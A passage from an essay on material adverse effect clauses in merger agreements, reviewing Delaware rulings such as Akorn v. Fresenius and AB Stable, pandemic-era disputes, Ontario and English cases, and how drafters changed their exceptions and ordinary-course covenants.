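In *MAC Litigation in Delaware Courts*, an essay written soon after *Hexion*, Londono accepts that opportunistic buyers may misuse the clause but argues that the judges overcorrected. In his view, the parties include a MAC clause so that the buyer can leave or renegotiate if the target deteriorates, and a clause that almost never works defeats that shared purpose. Such a clause may also discourage mergers, because buyers take on riskier targets when they have a way out.

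He objects more specifically that a buyer that borrows most of the price may rely on the target's cash flow to repay its lenders, so a year or two of poor earnings could hurt the buyer badly even if the business later recovers. Lamb left some room for this objection to the long-term viewpoint by assuming a long-term strategy only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". But Hexion was borrowing heavily and was backed by a private equity firm, and Lamb still looked for harm lasting years.

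The usual reply is that buyers could have changed the wording. Strine's June 2001 interpretation was public, and a buyer that disliked it could have asked for a stated period, a lower threshold or a different burden of proof. Yet Choi and Triantis observed that the typical clause was still vague almost a decade later.

The old phrase's survival is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Buyers who disliked the courts' reading might have kept the phrase out of habit or for fear of sending a bad signal. Sellers benefit from the narrow reading and would presumably want something in return for giving it up. But a buyer could get more protection without rewriting the definition by adding a separate condition, such as the minimum earnings in the Goodman Global agreement. Few buyers did this, which suggests that most were willing to accept a clause that would release them in court only after a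 disaster. They may have minded less because they could often use the clause to get a lower price without a trial.

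## The decisions that found a material adverse effect

*Akorn v. Fresenius* ended the run of failed claims ten years after *Hexion*. On April 24, 2017, Fresenius Kabi, a German maker of hospital drugs, agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic eye drops, injections and nasal sprays. The price was $34 a share, or $4.75 billion including about $450 million of debt. That day, at Fresenius's request, Akorn publicly repeated its forecast for the year.

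### The collapse of Akorn's earnings

Akorn's sales fell almost immediately. On July 21, two days after its shareholders approved the merger, it told Fresenius that second-quarter revenue was $199 million, against a plan of $243 million. Its chief executive, Raj Rai, blamed the shortfall on unexpected competition for its best-selling drugs and the loss of an important contract, and told Fresenius that most of the causes were temporary. The next quarters were worse. In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, Judge Laster (2018) compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, as *Hexion* had recommended.

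| Period | Revenue | Operating income | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2017 | −29% | −84% | −96% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | −29% | −89% | −105% |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 | −34% | −292% | −300% |
| All of 2017 | −25% | −105% | −113% |
| First quarter of 2018 | −27% | −134% | −170% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means a profit had become a loss. Akorn had grown every year from 2012 to 2016, and the slump did not show in the last quarter before signing.

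Stephan Sturm, who ran Fresenius's parent company, asked in July 2017 whether he could cancel the deal, and his team said "not at this point". In September, after another missed target, he wrote to colleagues that they had to "build our legal case". Akorn later offered this email as proof of buyer's remorse. Laster accepted that Sturm wanted out of the deal by then, but believed his testimony that he would not go to court without a valid claim. Laster thought Fresenius's executives saw Akorn's results as an MAE in the ordinary business sense. Their lawyers doubted they could prove one under Delaware law, so Fresenius kept preparing to close.

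### The general MAE

Fresenius eventually gave three reasons for leaving the merger, and Laster accepted all of them after a five-day trial. One was that Akorn's business as a whole had suffered an MAE, which Laster called a "General MAE".

The size of the decline was easy to establish, since Akorn's adjusted EBITDA for 2017 was 51 percent lower than the year before. Laster cited a treatise by the lawyers Lou Kling and Eileen Nugent, who observed that most courts had found an MAE when profits fell by 40 percent or more. He did not adopt 40 percent as a threshold, writing that a smaller fall might qualify and a larger one might not, as when IBP's earnings fell 64 percent in one quarter. He also cited earlier findings from outside Delaware, including a 1999 decision in which a federal court in Pennsylvania let a company out of a merger after its partner took a write-off larger than a year's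 net income and a regulator ended a stream of guaranteed revenue.

Akorn's decline had lasted a full year by the time of the trial, and its causes seemed likely to persist. Rai agreed he had no reason to expect the new competitors to withdraw, and Akorn's finance chief knew of no sign of an upturn. Since the signing, stock analysts had cut their EBITDA forecasts for 2018, 2019 and 2020 by 63 to 67 percent, compared with 11 to 15 percent for similar companies. They valued Akorn without the merger at $5 to $12 a share, whereas Akorn's own bank had put the midpoint of its valuation range at $32.13 when the board approved the deal.

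Akorn tried to offset the loss with the savings and extra sales that Fresenius expected from combining the two businesses. Laster refused to count them because the definition covered Akorn and its subsidiaries, not the merged company. Akorn also argued that there could be no MAE if Fresenius could still profit from the purchase. Laster replied that the agreement contained no such test. Contract law already excuses a party when events almost completely destroy the purpose of the bargain, and he saw no reason for companies to negotiate an MAE clause that only repeated that rule.

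The exceptions did not help Akorn either. Its lawyers blamed "industry headwinds", meaning the falling prices that had hurt generic drug makers since 2013, and the agreement did have an exception for general industry conditions. Laster used Miller's four categories of risk to interpret the exceptions. He classed new competitors for particular Akorn drugs and the loss of a particular contract as business risks, which the seller keeps. He also found that any industry-wide trouble had hurt Akorn disproportionately.

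Akorn's best argument was probably that Fresenius had known the risks. Before the signing, Fresenius's bankers had warned that a single drug, ephedrine, brought in about 20 percent of Akorn's revenue and might face new competitors. A Fresenius employee had called Akorn's schedule for new products "the definition of insanity". If an MAE had to come from unknown events, as *IBP* seemed to suggest, this evidence might have defeated Fresenius's claim. Laster held that it did not matter, because the parties could have excluded risks that Fresenius knew about or could have discovered, and they hadn't. If such knowledge counted against a buyer, one that inspected the target carefully would have less protection than one that didn't.

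### The regulatory MAE

The second ground was that Akorn had wrongly stated in the merger agreement that it complied with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These include rules on data integrity, which require a drug company to be able to show that its test records are genuine and complete. Under the bring-down condition, a false statement released Fresenius only if the gap between the statement and the truth would reasonably be expected to have an MAE.

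Fresenius learned of the problem from an anonymous whistleblower, who wrote in October 2017 and again, at greater length, in November. The agreement gave Fresenius "reasonable access" to Akorn's employees and records, so it sent in a data consulting firm and lawyers who specialized in FDA enforcement. Akorn had its merger lawyers monitor this investigation instead of conducting its own. Laster concluded that Akorn did not want to find anything that would endanger the sale.

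In 2016 a consultant hired by Akorn reported that any employee at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, could add, change or delete electronic data, and that Akorn had not switched on the function that records who did so. The consultant had assessed more than 120 drug companies and ranked Akorn among the three worst. He testified that he would not expect some of its failures even "at a company that made Styrofoam cups". In August 2017 Akorn's head of quality signed a submission to the FDA that, in Laster's view, he knew contained fabricated data, when withdrawing the drug application would have alerted Fresenius.

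Laster considered the nature and cost of this problem to decide whether it was material. The FDA relies on data that companies supply, so a drug maker that can't vouch for its data may have to repeat tests, recall products and wait years for approvals. He estimated that repairing the systems and waiting for delayed products would reduce Akorn's value by about $900 million. That was 21 percent of the $4.3 billion Fresenius had agreed to pay for the shares, and he judged that a reasonable buyer with a long-term view would consider such a loss material.

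This figure is not comparable with the 40 percent rule of thumb, which concerns annual profits. Profits can halve for a year and recover, while the $900 million is an estimate of lasting damage to the company's value. Because that estimate already accounts for duration, a smaller percentage may be enough. Still, Laster had no precedent for 21 percent and warned readers not to treat it as a bright line. A different judge could have accepted the same estimate and set the threshold at 30 percent.

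The words "reasonably be expected" also mattered, because the FDA had not yet taken any action that cost Akorn $900 million. Laster required more than a risk of severe harm. He could be fairly confident about Akorn because failures already existed at several of its sites, and the main uncertainty was how much they would cost to fix. Holly, by contrast, had been unable to show how likely Frontier was to lose the Beverly Hills lawsuit.

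### The ordinary-course covenant and the appeal

The third ground didn't depend on an MAE. Akorn had promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to run its business in the ordinary course "in all material respects". After signing, it replaced regular audits at several sites with "verification" audits, which checked only whether staff had dealt with old problems and so could not reveal new ones. It ended the outside consultant's inspections and refused to let its IT staff work on data integrity. One executive told a quality manager in July 2017 that "we are not actioning any Data Integrity activities in 2017". Employees often heard that the work could wait until Fresenius took over.

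Since "material" excluded only trivial failures in the covenant, Laster compared Akorn's conduct with that of a normal drug company and did not need to estimate lost earnings. Akorn's managers showed the moral hazard that Gilson and Schwartz described, because they put off repairs that the buyer would soon have to pay for. But the covenant covered this conduct directly, as Miller had said it would.

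Akorn argued that Fresenius had broken promises of its own, and a party in material breach could not use these rights to terminate. For about a week in February 2018, Fresenius had pursued a slower route to antitrust approval. Laster considered this a technical breach but not a material one, because Fresenius soon changed course and approval was close when it ended the agreement in April. In a single case, he applied different thresholds of materiality to a fall in earnings, a regulatory failure, a change in management practice and a week's delay.

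The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in a short order on December 7, 2018. It agreed that the evidence supported both the general MAE and the regulatory one, and found no need to rule on the covenant. The court also approved Laster's use of *IBP* and *Hexion*, so *Akorn* did not loosen the test. Akorn filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, which fits the prediction that its troubles would last, although losing the sale presumably made them worse.

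### Fraud without an MAE: Channel v. Boston Scientific

A year later, another Delaware case also involved false data at a company regulated by the FDA, but the buyer lost. In November 2017 Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, agreed to buy Channel Medsystems for up to $275 million. Channel's only product was a device that treats heavy menstrual bleeding by freezing the lining of the uterus, and the acquisition depended on the FDA approving the device. In December, Channel discovered that its head of quality had falsified documents while stealing about $2.6 million from the company. Some of the false information had gone to the FDA.

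Channel told Boston Scientific and the FDA, hired outside experts and repeated the affected work. The FDA accepted Channel's plan in April 2018, but Boston Scientific ended the agreement the next month. Like Fresenius, it cited the target's false statements about regulatory compliance. The FDA approved the device in March 2019, well before the deadline in the merger agreement.

In *Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific* (2019), Chancellor Andre Bouchard agreed that several of Channel's statements had been false, but he ordered Boston Scientific to complete the purchase because it had not shown that the falsehoods would reasonably be expected to have an MAE. The case differed from Akorn's in the likely effect on the business, although the fraud sounds at least as alarming as Akorn's poor record-keeping and concerned Channel's only product. One employee had caused Channel's problem, the company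 could check his work, and the regulator had agreed to a solution by the time Boston Scientific withdrew. Akorn still had no timetable for its repairs when its case went to trial.

### A false "no MAE" statement: Paragon Metals v. Smith

A buyer may also discover the harm only after it has paid. In *Paragon Metals v. Smith*, the private equity firm Stellex bought the car-parts maker Paragon Metals from its founder, Michael Smith, for $100 million. They signed in December 2018 and closed on January 31, 2019. Smith had stated in the agreement that nothing since the end of 2017 "has had or would reasonably be expected to have" an MAE. He also stated that he knew of no major customer that would reduce its purchases.

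Both statements were false, according to *Paragon Metal Holdings, LLC v. Smith* (Rennie, 2025), a decision of Delaware's Superior Court, which hears claims for damages. Fiat Chrysler and the transmission maker ZF were two of Paragon's three largest customers, and their purchases totaled about $38.5 million in 2018. Before the closing, both had told Paragon they would buy fewer parts, and ZF had found a second supplier. Smith had persuaded ZF to leave its lower forecasts out of a contract, removed ZF's cancellation letter from an email to Stellex, and thrown away his work phone.

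Rennie found that the lost orders made it reasonably likely that Paragon would default on the bank loan that financed the purchase and might go bankrupt. He reasoned that bankruptcy is an MAE, but did not hold that the lost orders themselves were one. He therefore did not need to find a percentage fall in earnings or ask how many years it would last.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the merger cases. The measure of earnings in *Hexion* excluded the effect of the target's debt, and in *Akorn* Laster valued the target apart from the buyer's plans for it. The loan in *Paragon* existed only because Stellex was buying the company, and Stellex's lawyers argued that the loan roughly doubled Paragon's debt. The same lost orders might not have threatened a buyer that paid cash. Smith's side argued that Stellex had shown no lasting harm, but apparently did not object to counting the loan.

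Rennie still decided for Smith because he thought Stellex had ignored obvious warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in July 2026. Griffiths (2026), in *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith*, held that missing warning signs is not the same as deliberately avoiding the truth, especially when the seller has lied in answer to a direct question. Smith appealed against the finding that his "no MAE" statement was false, arguing that a decline in orders could not make it false. Griffiths replied that the finding rested on the risk of bankruptcy, which Smith had not challenged, so the court left the finding in place without examining the reasoning behind it.

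The law firm Mayer Brown nevertheless advises sellers to take it seriously. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *Are Hints Disclosures?*, suggest that a seller making a forward-looking "no MAE" statement consider how bad news would affect the company under the buyer's financing. They also note that Stellex had blamed other causes for the company's troubles, including Covid and a strike at General Motors. Rennie treated this as a question of damages, because those events did not affect whether the statement was true at closing. The Superior Court still has to assess the damages.

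A fraud claim like this one differs from a refusal to close in what the buyer must prove and what it can win. To keep its money, Fresenius had to show that Akorn's statements were false and the consequences serious, but not that anyone had lied. An honest seller can therefore lose the sale if its company collapses. Stellex already owned Paragon and wanted compensation. It had to prove that Smith knowingly made a false statement, meaning Stellex to act on it, and that Stellex justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

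The MAE statement added little to Stellex's case because the parties had anticipated the problem and covered it in a specific statement about customers. Smith's statement was false once he knew that one of them would buy less and failed to list it, and the judge could establish this from emails and forecasts. Rennie repeated his view that conduct which did not breach the customer statement could not breach the MAE statement either.

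### Removing "material" from the test: JanCo v. ISS

Another Superior Court case shows how much the word "material" matters. In 2021 ISS, a Danish facilities company, sold its American cleaning business to JanCo for $80 million. ISS stated that nothing since June 30 had caused, or could be expected to cause, an MAE on the business, and it promised to compensate JanCo for losses if its statements proved false. But the agreement contained a "materiality scrape", a common term that requires a judge to disregard words like "material" when deciding whether a statement was false for the purpose of compensation.

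Judge Adams (2025; not the Kenneth Adams who writes about drafting), in *JanCo FS 2, LLC v. ISS Facility Services, Inc*, inserted the definition of an MAE into ISS's statement and then struck out "material". ISS had therefore promised that the business had suffered no adverse effect at all. JanCo easily cleared what the judge called a "low hurdle" (Noreuil and Stanger, *Delaware Case Applying Indemnification Materiality Scrape Creates Risks for the Unwary*). The business had been short of workers and had to pay for overtime and temporary staff, and a new personnel system had caused delays. Almost any company has problems like these over five months.

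ISS objected that this reading was too broad. Judge Adams answered that other terms limited ISS's exposure. JanCo could claim only if its losses exceeded $500,000, and it could collect at most 12.5 percent of the price, or $10 million. She reasoned that if JanCo first had to prove a full MAE, its losses would always be far above the minimum and also above the maximum, so neither number would have a purpose. In effect, the parties had used two dollar figures, rather than the word "material", to address the size of losses.

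Her argument required a rough idea of how large an MAE is, and she used a 40 percent fall in profits or a 50 percent fall in revenue. Laster had offered the 40 percent figure as an observation about past cases, and the 50 percent figure he cited was for earnings, not revenue. Seven years later, a judge was using such numbers as benchmarks, which suggests that a vague term can gradually take on a rough numerical meaning even when nobody adopts a threshold.

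JanCo won no damages, because it presented a single figure for all its complaints and could not say how much of the loss came from this one breach. Its fraud claim also failed, because ISS had told it about the staff shortage and the new system, so it could not have believed the business had no problems. Neither company had correctly worked out what their agreement meant, even after the trial, and the judge thought this made it harder to believe that ISS had knowingly broken it. Noreuil and Stanger add that the judge left out the list of exceptions when she inserted the definition. ISS might have used the exception for industry conditions, since one of JanCo's advisers had described the labor shortage as "consistent with the market". Noreuil and Stanger recommend that parties exclude the "no MAE" statement from such terms.

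### The evidence that persuaded judges

Dhanawade and colleagues quote a Delaware judge who compared an MAE to a tornado in Delaware, "frequently alleged but rarely shown to exist". *Akorn* best illustrates the evidence needed to prove one. Fresenius could cite four quarters of actual results, causes that Akorn's own executives expected to continue, forecasts from independent analysts, and a comparison with similar companies. An economist, Daniel Fischel, also testified about how much value Akorn had lost, which was evidence that Tyson had lacked in *IBP*.

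Collecting this evidence took a lot of work even though the collapse was obvious. The parties had eleven weeks to prepare. They questioned 54 people under oath before the trial and introduced 1,892 exhibits, and 16 witnesses testified in court. A contract that let Fresenius leave if annual EBITDA fell by 40 percent would have led to the same finding of a general MAE in an afternoon. But it would not have covered the unreliable data, whose cost had not yet appeared in the accounts.

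The evidence about data also depended on Fresenius's contractual right to information. A whistleblower told Fresenius where to look, and that right let its own experts check the allegations while Akorn avoided investigating them. Without it, Fresenius would have had to decide whether to close based only on two anonymous letters.

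## Pandemic-era cases

In March 2020, many buyers had recently agreed to pay pre-pandemic prices for hotels, shops and yoga studios that then had to shut. Most of their agreements did not mention pandemics. Unlike Fresenius, which had a full year of Akorn's results to show a judge, many of these buyers had to decide whether to complete their purchases after only a few weeks, when nobody knew how long the shutdowns would last.

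### Fifteen hotels and the word "calamities"

In September 2019 the Korean financial group Mirae agreed to buy Strategic Hotels & Resorts, which owned fifteen luxury hotels, from a subsidiary of the Chinese insurer Anbang for $5.8 billion. The sale was due to close on April 17, 2020, but by early March lenders had stopped making large hotel loans and guests were canceling. Mirae refused to close, and the seller sued.

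Laster, who had decided *Akorn*, also heard *AB Stable VIII LLC v MAPS Hotels and Resorts One LLC* (2020). He noted that a court would normally ask first whether the harm was material. Both sides had hired experts and argued the point at length, but he assumed that the harm was material and went straight to the exceptions, as the Tennessee judge had done in the Genesco case. His opinion therefore does not decide whether it is an MAE when a hotel company loses nearly all of its trade for a few months.

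None of the definition's nine exceptions mentioned pandemics. The seller relied on four of them, including changes in the industry and "natural disasters or calamities". Mirae argued that a judge had to look for the root cause of the harm. In its view, the fall in demand for hotel rooms was only a symptom of the pandemic, and the seller still bore that risk because the agreement did not name pandemics. Laster found that nothing in the definition required this. Exceptions for missed forecasts usually add that the underlying cause may still count, so lawyers know how to write such a requirement.

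Mirae also argued that "calamities" covered only events like natural disasters, which it described as sudden, caused by earth, water, fire or air, and harmful to property. This reading would include an oil-well blowout but exclude a virus. Laster replied that a drought develops over years and that a meteor strike does not originate on Earth. He saw no reason to put damage to property above the suffering of living beings. Covid-19 plainly fits the dictionary definition of a calamity as an event that causes great loss or distress.

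The rest of the definition supported the same reading. It had no disproportionate-effect rule, although a 2019 survey by the law firm Nixon Peabody found one in 87 percent of agreements. It excluded anything Mirae knew about at signing, and it measured harm against Strategic's past results, not its forecasts. Mirae could not explain why it would have accepted all the similar risks but not this one.

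The buyer's best evidence was that Strategic and Anbang had both considered pandemics before. Strategic had listed them among its risks every year while it was publicly traded, and a company that Anbang bought in 2015 had named them in its merger agreement. Laster answered that specific words can cover only dangers the drafters have already imagined, and that if judges read general words narrowly, nobody could assign the risk of a disaster no one had foreseen.

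Both "calamities" and "material" are vague, but Laster could apply "calamities" with a dictionary because the dispute was about what kind of event had occurred. To apply "material", he would have had to decide how long travelers would stay away and what the hotels would be worth when they returned.

### Why a reasonable response was still a breach

Mirae lost its MAE claim but still got out of the deal because the seller had broken a promise to run the business "only in the ordinary course of business consistent with past practice", apart from immaterial departures. In March 2020 Strategic closed two hotels and kept the other thirteen in a state it called "closed but open". Those thirteen shut their restaurants, pools, gyms and shops, and offered room service only until dinner. Strategic laid off or furloughed the equivalent of more than 5,200 full-time employees. It spent 76 percent less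 on marketing that April than a year earlier, and its top executive admitted at trial that it had made "major material changes".

Laster thought these changes were reasonable and that the pandemic justified them. The seller argued that they were therefore ordinary, since any hotel company would do the same in a pandemic. Laster disagreed because the promise used the words "only" and "consistent with past practice", which meant comparing the changes with Strategic's own history and not with what other hotels did. The covenant in *Akorn* had lacked those words, so he could also look at other drug companies there. Two nearby promises required only "commercially reasonable efforts", but this one had no such limit. The seller also needed Mirae's consent for anything outside the ordinary course, and it would almost never have had to ask if every sensible reaction to an emergency counted as ordinary.

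An earlier Delaware case, *Cooper Tire*, supported Laster. The minority partner in the American tire maker's Chinese joint venture opposed a merger, and the partner's chairman had workers seize the factory. Cooper stopped paying suppliers that still shipped to the plant. The judge thought this may have been reasonable but still found that it breached the ordinary-course covenant. Laster distinguished another case, in which a credit card business had offered customers unusually low interest rates to match its competitors, because the judge there had found that the rates and the number of accounts were in line with the company's past practice.

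The outcome seems less strange given that, under ordinary contract law, a company that promises a result is liable if it fails to deliver it, however hard it tried. Laster also explained that the MAE condition mainly protects a buyer against a fall in the company's value, while the covenant assures the buyer that it will receive the same business it agreed to buy. Mirae's expert pointed out that reopening the hotels would mean rehiring and retraining staff, restocking supplies and dealing with unions. Mirae would have faced that work whether or not the seller had been right to close the hotels.

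The seller objected that this reading defeated the parties' bargain, which had assigned the risk of a calamity to Mirae, since hotels can hardly go through a pandemic without changing how they operate. Laster replied that the parties could have written the covenant so that only an MAE would breach it, which would also have made the MAE exceptions apply. They had instead chosen the much lower threshold of "in all material respects".

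The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in December 2021. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Delaware Supreme Court Speaks on ‘Ordinary Course’ Covenants* (2021) notes that the justices found a breach even though the hotels' steps were reasonable and matched those of others in the industry. They pointed out that the seller could have asked first for Mirae's consent, which Mirae could not unreasonably withhold. But hotels had only days to react that March, and a buyer hoping to leave a deal has little reason to reply quickly. Still, a prompt request would have strengthened the seller's position, because if Mirae had refused, the dispute would have been about whether its refusal was reasonable.

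Mirae also had a ground for refusing to close that was unrelated to Covid. A man who had fought Anbang over trademarks for years had forged a contract and filed fake deeds to some of the hotels. Anbang told Mirae little about him, and the title insurers refused to provide the coverage that the agreement required. The trial judge held that this title insurance condition had failed too, so the covenant ruling probably mattered more to other sellers than to Anbang. Mirae recovered its deposit of about $581 million, its legal fees and $3.7 million in other costs.

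### Cake decorations and yoga studios

On March 6, 2020, the private equity firm Kohlberg agreed to buy DecoPac, which sells cake decorations to supermarket bakeries. The price was $550 million, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Snow Phipps Group, LLC v. KCAKE Acquisition, Inc, et al*. DecoPac's sales then plunged because people stopped holding parties. Kohlberg withdrew in April, arguing that the decline could reasonably be expected to grow into an MAE.

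Vice Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick disagreed. Sales had rebounded in the two weeks before Kohlberg withdrew, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2021) reports, and nobody was projecting a sustained drop. She added that even material harm would not have counted, because it was related to government orders and the agreement had an exception for changes in the law. Like Laster, she did not ask whether the virus was the root cause.

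Kohlberg also claimed that DecoPac had broken its ordinary-course covenant by drawing heavily on its credit line and cutting costs. But DecoPac had drawn on the line before and had a history of cutting costs when sales fell, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. Its past practice protected it, while Strategic had no precedent for closing its restaurants and sending home thousands of workers. A company that has been through bad years may have more freedom under such a covenant than one that has always done well.

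The remaining obstacle was the loan. The seller could demand a closing only if Kohlberg's lenders provided the money, and they had not. McCormick found that Kohlberg had failed to use its "reasonable best efforts" to get it. Kohlberg had built a pessimistic financial model without asking DecoPac for information, ignored a new forecast based on actual sales, and demanded changes to the lenders' terms. She held that Kohlberg could not rely on the missing loan when its own breach had contributed to the loan's absence, and she ordered Kohlberg to close.

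*Level 4 Yoga* (2022) concerned a November 2019 agreement by CorePower Yoga to buy the studios of Level 4, one of its large franchisees, in stages from April 1, 2020. The studios shut in mid-March, and CorePower refused to go ahead. The judge, Joseph Slights, found no MAE because, about two weeks into the closures, CorePower had no good reason to expect them to cause lasting harm.

Slights found that Level 4 had kept to its past practice when it closed every studio, because that practice included following the franchisor's instructions and CorePower itself had told its franchisees to close. The closure still looks like a clearer departure from routine than closing two hotels out of fifteen. Slights ordered CorePower to complete the purchase.

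### A Medicare cut of uncertain length

Slights had already decided a similar question of timing in a case unrelated to the virus. In January 2021 the medical technology company Hillrom agreed to buy Bardy Diagnostics, a start-up whose only product was a patch that records a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days. Medicare, the American health program for older people, had paid about $365 a patch for years, and both companies expected it to pay at least as much in future. Two weeks after they signed, the contractor that set the rate cut it to $42.68 in Texas and $49.70 in New Jersey, where Bardy analyzed its recordings.

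*Bardy Diagnostics, Inc. v. Hill-Rom, Inc. and Barcelona Merger Sub, Inc.* (Slights, 2021) put the cut in Medicare's payment rate for Bardy's heart monitor at approximately 86 percent. Both companies thought the cut was a mistake, and Hillrom supported Bardy's efforts to have it corrected. Three days before the planned closing, Hillrom gave up and claimed a material adverse effect. In April the Medicare contractor raised the rate to about $133, still 64 percent below the old one.

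Slights was satisfied that Hillrom had acted in good faith and did not have buyer's remorse. Hillrom still lost because it could not prove that the low rate would last. The contractor gives no reasons for its decisions and can change a rate at any time, so neither company could predict what Medicare would be paying in two years. As in *Frontier v. Holly*, the party with the burden of proof lost because the future was hard to predict.

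Slights also held that the new rate fell within an exception for changes in health care law. That exception did not cover changes that hurt Bardy disproportionately compared with "similarly situated" companies, and Slights treated only iRhythm, Bardy's main competitor, as similarly situated. iRhythm earned an estimated 96 percent of its revenue from a similar patch and suffered in much the same way. Two other companies sold such patches but made most of their money from different devices, so they had much less to lose. If Slights had included them, Bardy would have looked much worse off than its peers.

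Another part of the contract gave Hillrom some protection by tying part of the price to Bardy's future revenue, so a lower Medicare rate would reduce what Hillrom paid. The parties did not need to define "material" for this purpose because the payments would depend on sales.

### Courts in Ontario and England

Ontario judges took a different view of the ordinary-course covenant. In *Fairstone v. Duo Bank*, decided two days after *AB Stable*, a judge found that a consumer lender had stayed within the ordinary course when it took prudent, temporary steps to cope with the pandemic. He thought that a general promise about operations should not return to the seller a risk that the MAE clause had specifically given to the buyer, and he ordered the bank to complete the purchase. *Cineplex v. Cineworld* (2021) concerned a C$2.8 billion purchase of Canada's largest cinema chain. The agreement made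 an exception for outbreaks of illness, so the buyer argued instead that Cineplex had breached the covenant by delaying payments to its landlords and suppliers. The judge rejected this for similar reasons and awarded Cineplex C$1.24 billion in damages. In England, *Travelport v. WEX* (2020) depended on the disproportionate-effect rule. WEX had agreed to pay about $1.7 billion for two companies that handled payments for travel businesses, and the MAE definition had an exception for pandemics. The sellers wanted the two companies compared with other travel payment companies, which had also collapsed. The judge found that travel payments was not a separate industry and compared them with companies that handled payments between businesses generally. That favored WEX, which later settled and bought the two companies for $577.5 million, about a third of the original price.

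### How much work the word "material" did

The table compares the cases that reached a final judgment.

| Case | Was the harm material? | Did an exception apply? | Ordinary-course covenant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AB Stable* | Assumed | Yes, calamities | Broken | Buyer released |
| *Snow Phipps* | No | Yes, as a second reason | Kept | Buyer ordered to close |
| *Level 4 Yoga* | No | n/a | Kept | Buyer ordered to close |
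| *Bardy* | Not proved | Yes, as a second reason | n/a | Buyer ordered to close |
| *Fairstone* | No | Yes, as a second reason | Kept | Buyer ordered to close |
| *Cineplex* | Not claimed | Yes, outbreaks of illness | Kept | Buyer paid damages |

In the pandemic cases, the exceptions to the MAE clause and the covenant about daily operations decided more of the outcomes than the clause's vague core. The only buyer that escaped its deal had assumed the risk of a calamity, but it could leave because the seller broke the covenant and did not meet a condition about title insurance. In *Cineplex* the exception was clear enough that the buyer did not claim an MAE. In *Snow Phipps*, *Bardy* and *Fairstone* the buyers would have lost even if they had proved that the harm was material.

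The core of the clause still had some effect. In four of the six cases the judge found that the buyer had not shown lasting harm, and in *Level 4 Yoga* the judge reached that result without needing an exception. But lasting harm was hard to prove so early, because a hotel owner in April 2020 could say how many employees it had sent home but not how many guests it would have in 2022.

These cases also weaken Thomas's argument that exceptions rarely matter in Delaware because judges seldom get as far as applying them. Three judges there applied them within eight months, and one began the analysis with them. Thomas could reply that the exceptions did not change the outcome of any of the three cases, since Mirae got out of its deal anyway and the buyers of DecoPac and Bardy had already failed to prove lasting harm.

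### Tiffany and Taubman

Two of the largest disputes, including the one between LVMH and Tiffany, ended in settlements at a lower price before trial. LVMH, the French luxury group, had agreed in November 2019 to buy the jeweler for $135 a share, or about $16.2 billion. In September 2020 it said it could not close, partly because the French government had asked it to delay. Tiffany sued in Delaware, and LVMH countersued, claiming a material adverse effect. The merger agreement's definition of that term had exceptions for the protests in Hong Kong and the "yellow vest" protests in France but did not name pandemics, and LVMH argued that the omission was deliberate. In October the companies agreed on $131.50 a share, which cut the price by 2.6 percent and saved LVMH about $425 million.

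Simon Property Group got a much larger reduction. In February 2020 it had agreed to buy 80 percent of the mall owner Taubman for $52.50 a share, or about $3.6 billion. Their agreement did name pandemics as an exception, subject to the disproportionate-effect rule. Simon withdrew in June, claiming that the pandemic had hurt Taubman more than other mall owners. It also accused Taubman of failing to cut spending as its competitors had, which Simon said broke Taubman's promises about how it would run the business. They settled in November, shortly before trial, at $43 a share, 18 percent less than the original price.

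Tiffany's price barely moved, while Taubman's shareholders took a much larger cut even though their agreement named pandemics as an exception and Tiffany's did not. The wording alone can't explain this difference. Tiffany's sales had largely recovered by the autumn, but the outlook for malls was still poor, so Simon had more to gain from leaving than Tiffany's buyer did. Both pairs of companies also settled before Laster ruled on November 30, so they bargained without knowing how a Delaware judge would treat an exception that did not mention pandemics.

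Simon's complaint about spending also shows how awkward the covenant can be for a seller. Mirae got out of its deal because Strategic had cut its operations drastically, whereas Simon claimed a right to end its deal because Taubman had not cut enough. A seller that fears both accusations can protect itself only by agreeing on a response with the buyer or by negotiating a more flexible covenant before it signs.

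### How drafters responded

Some lawyers had named pandemics in MAE definitions before 2020. Laster cites a study by the law professors Matthew Jennejohn, Julian Nyarko and Eric Talley of 1,702 definitions in deals since 2003. Fewer than 12 percent named pandemics, and another 36 percent used a broad term such as "calamities" or "act of God". The share naming pandemics reached about 23 percent by 2019. Broad terms became more common after the 2008 financial crisis, and references to pandemics first appeared around then, perhaps because of the 2009 swine flu.

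Coates, who testified for Mirae, found a higher rate in 144 deals worth more than $1 billion from the year before the hotel agreement. A third excepted pandemics or something similar, such as epidemics or influenza, while 87 percent excepted natural disasters, crises or calamities. The seller's expert, Steven Davidoff Solomon, found the word "pandemic" in 29 of the agreements. In 17 of these, the drafters treated it as a type of natural disaster, calamity or similar event. Laster thought the studies were too inconsistent to support a strong conclusion, but they did refute the idea that a general term can never include a pandemic.

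Guhan Subramanian and Caley Petrucci's *Deals in the Time of Pandemic* (2021) examined about 1,300 transactions and found a sharp rise in exceptions that named pandemics after the outbreak. This fits the clause's history, in which drafters add each disaster to the list of exceptions after it happens. The change may also make it riskier for sellers to leave pandemics out. In 2019 the omission meant little because most agreements didn't mention them. If nearly every agreement names them, a judge could more easily conclude that parties who left them out did so on purpose.

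Subramanian and Petrucci also argued that lawyers and scholars had concentrated on the MAE clause and neglected its connection with the ordinary-course covenant. *AB Stable* gave sellers good reason to ask for changes to the covenant. The court's reasoning suggests that deleting "consistent with past practice" would let a judge compare the seller with other companies facing the same emergency, and that promising only "commercially reasonable efforts" would excuse a seller that had tried to keep to its routine but could not. Many agreements signed during the pandemic went further and expressly allowed reasonable measures in response to Covid-19 or government health orders.

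Buyers have reason to resist a covenant that allows any reasonable response to an emergency, because the seller could close half its hotels and the buyer would still have to buy them unless it could prove an MAE. The parties could instead let the seller act immediately in an emergency but require it to notify the buyer and discuss any lasting changes. Strategic could then have closed its restaurants in March without a breach, and Mirae would have had a say in when and how they reopened.

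## How AI capability thresholds are written and made binding

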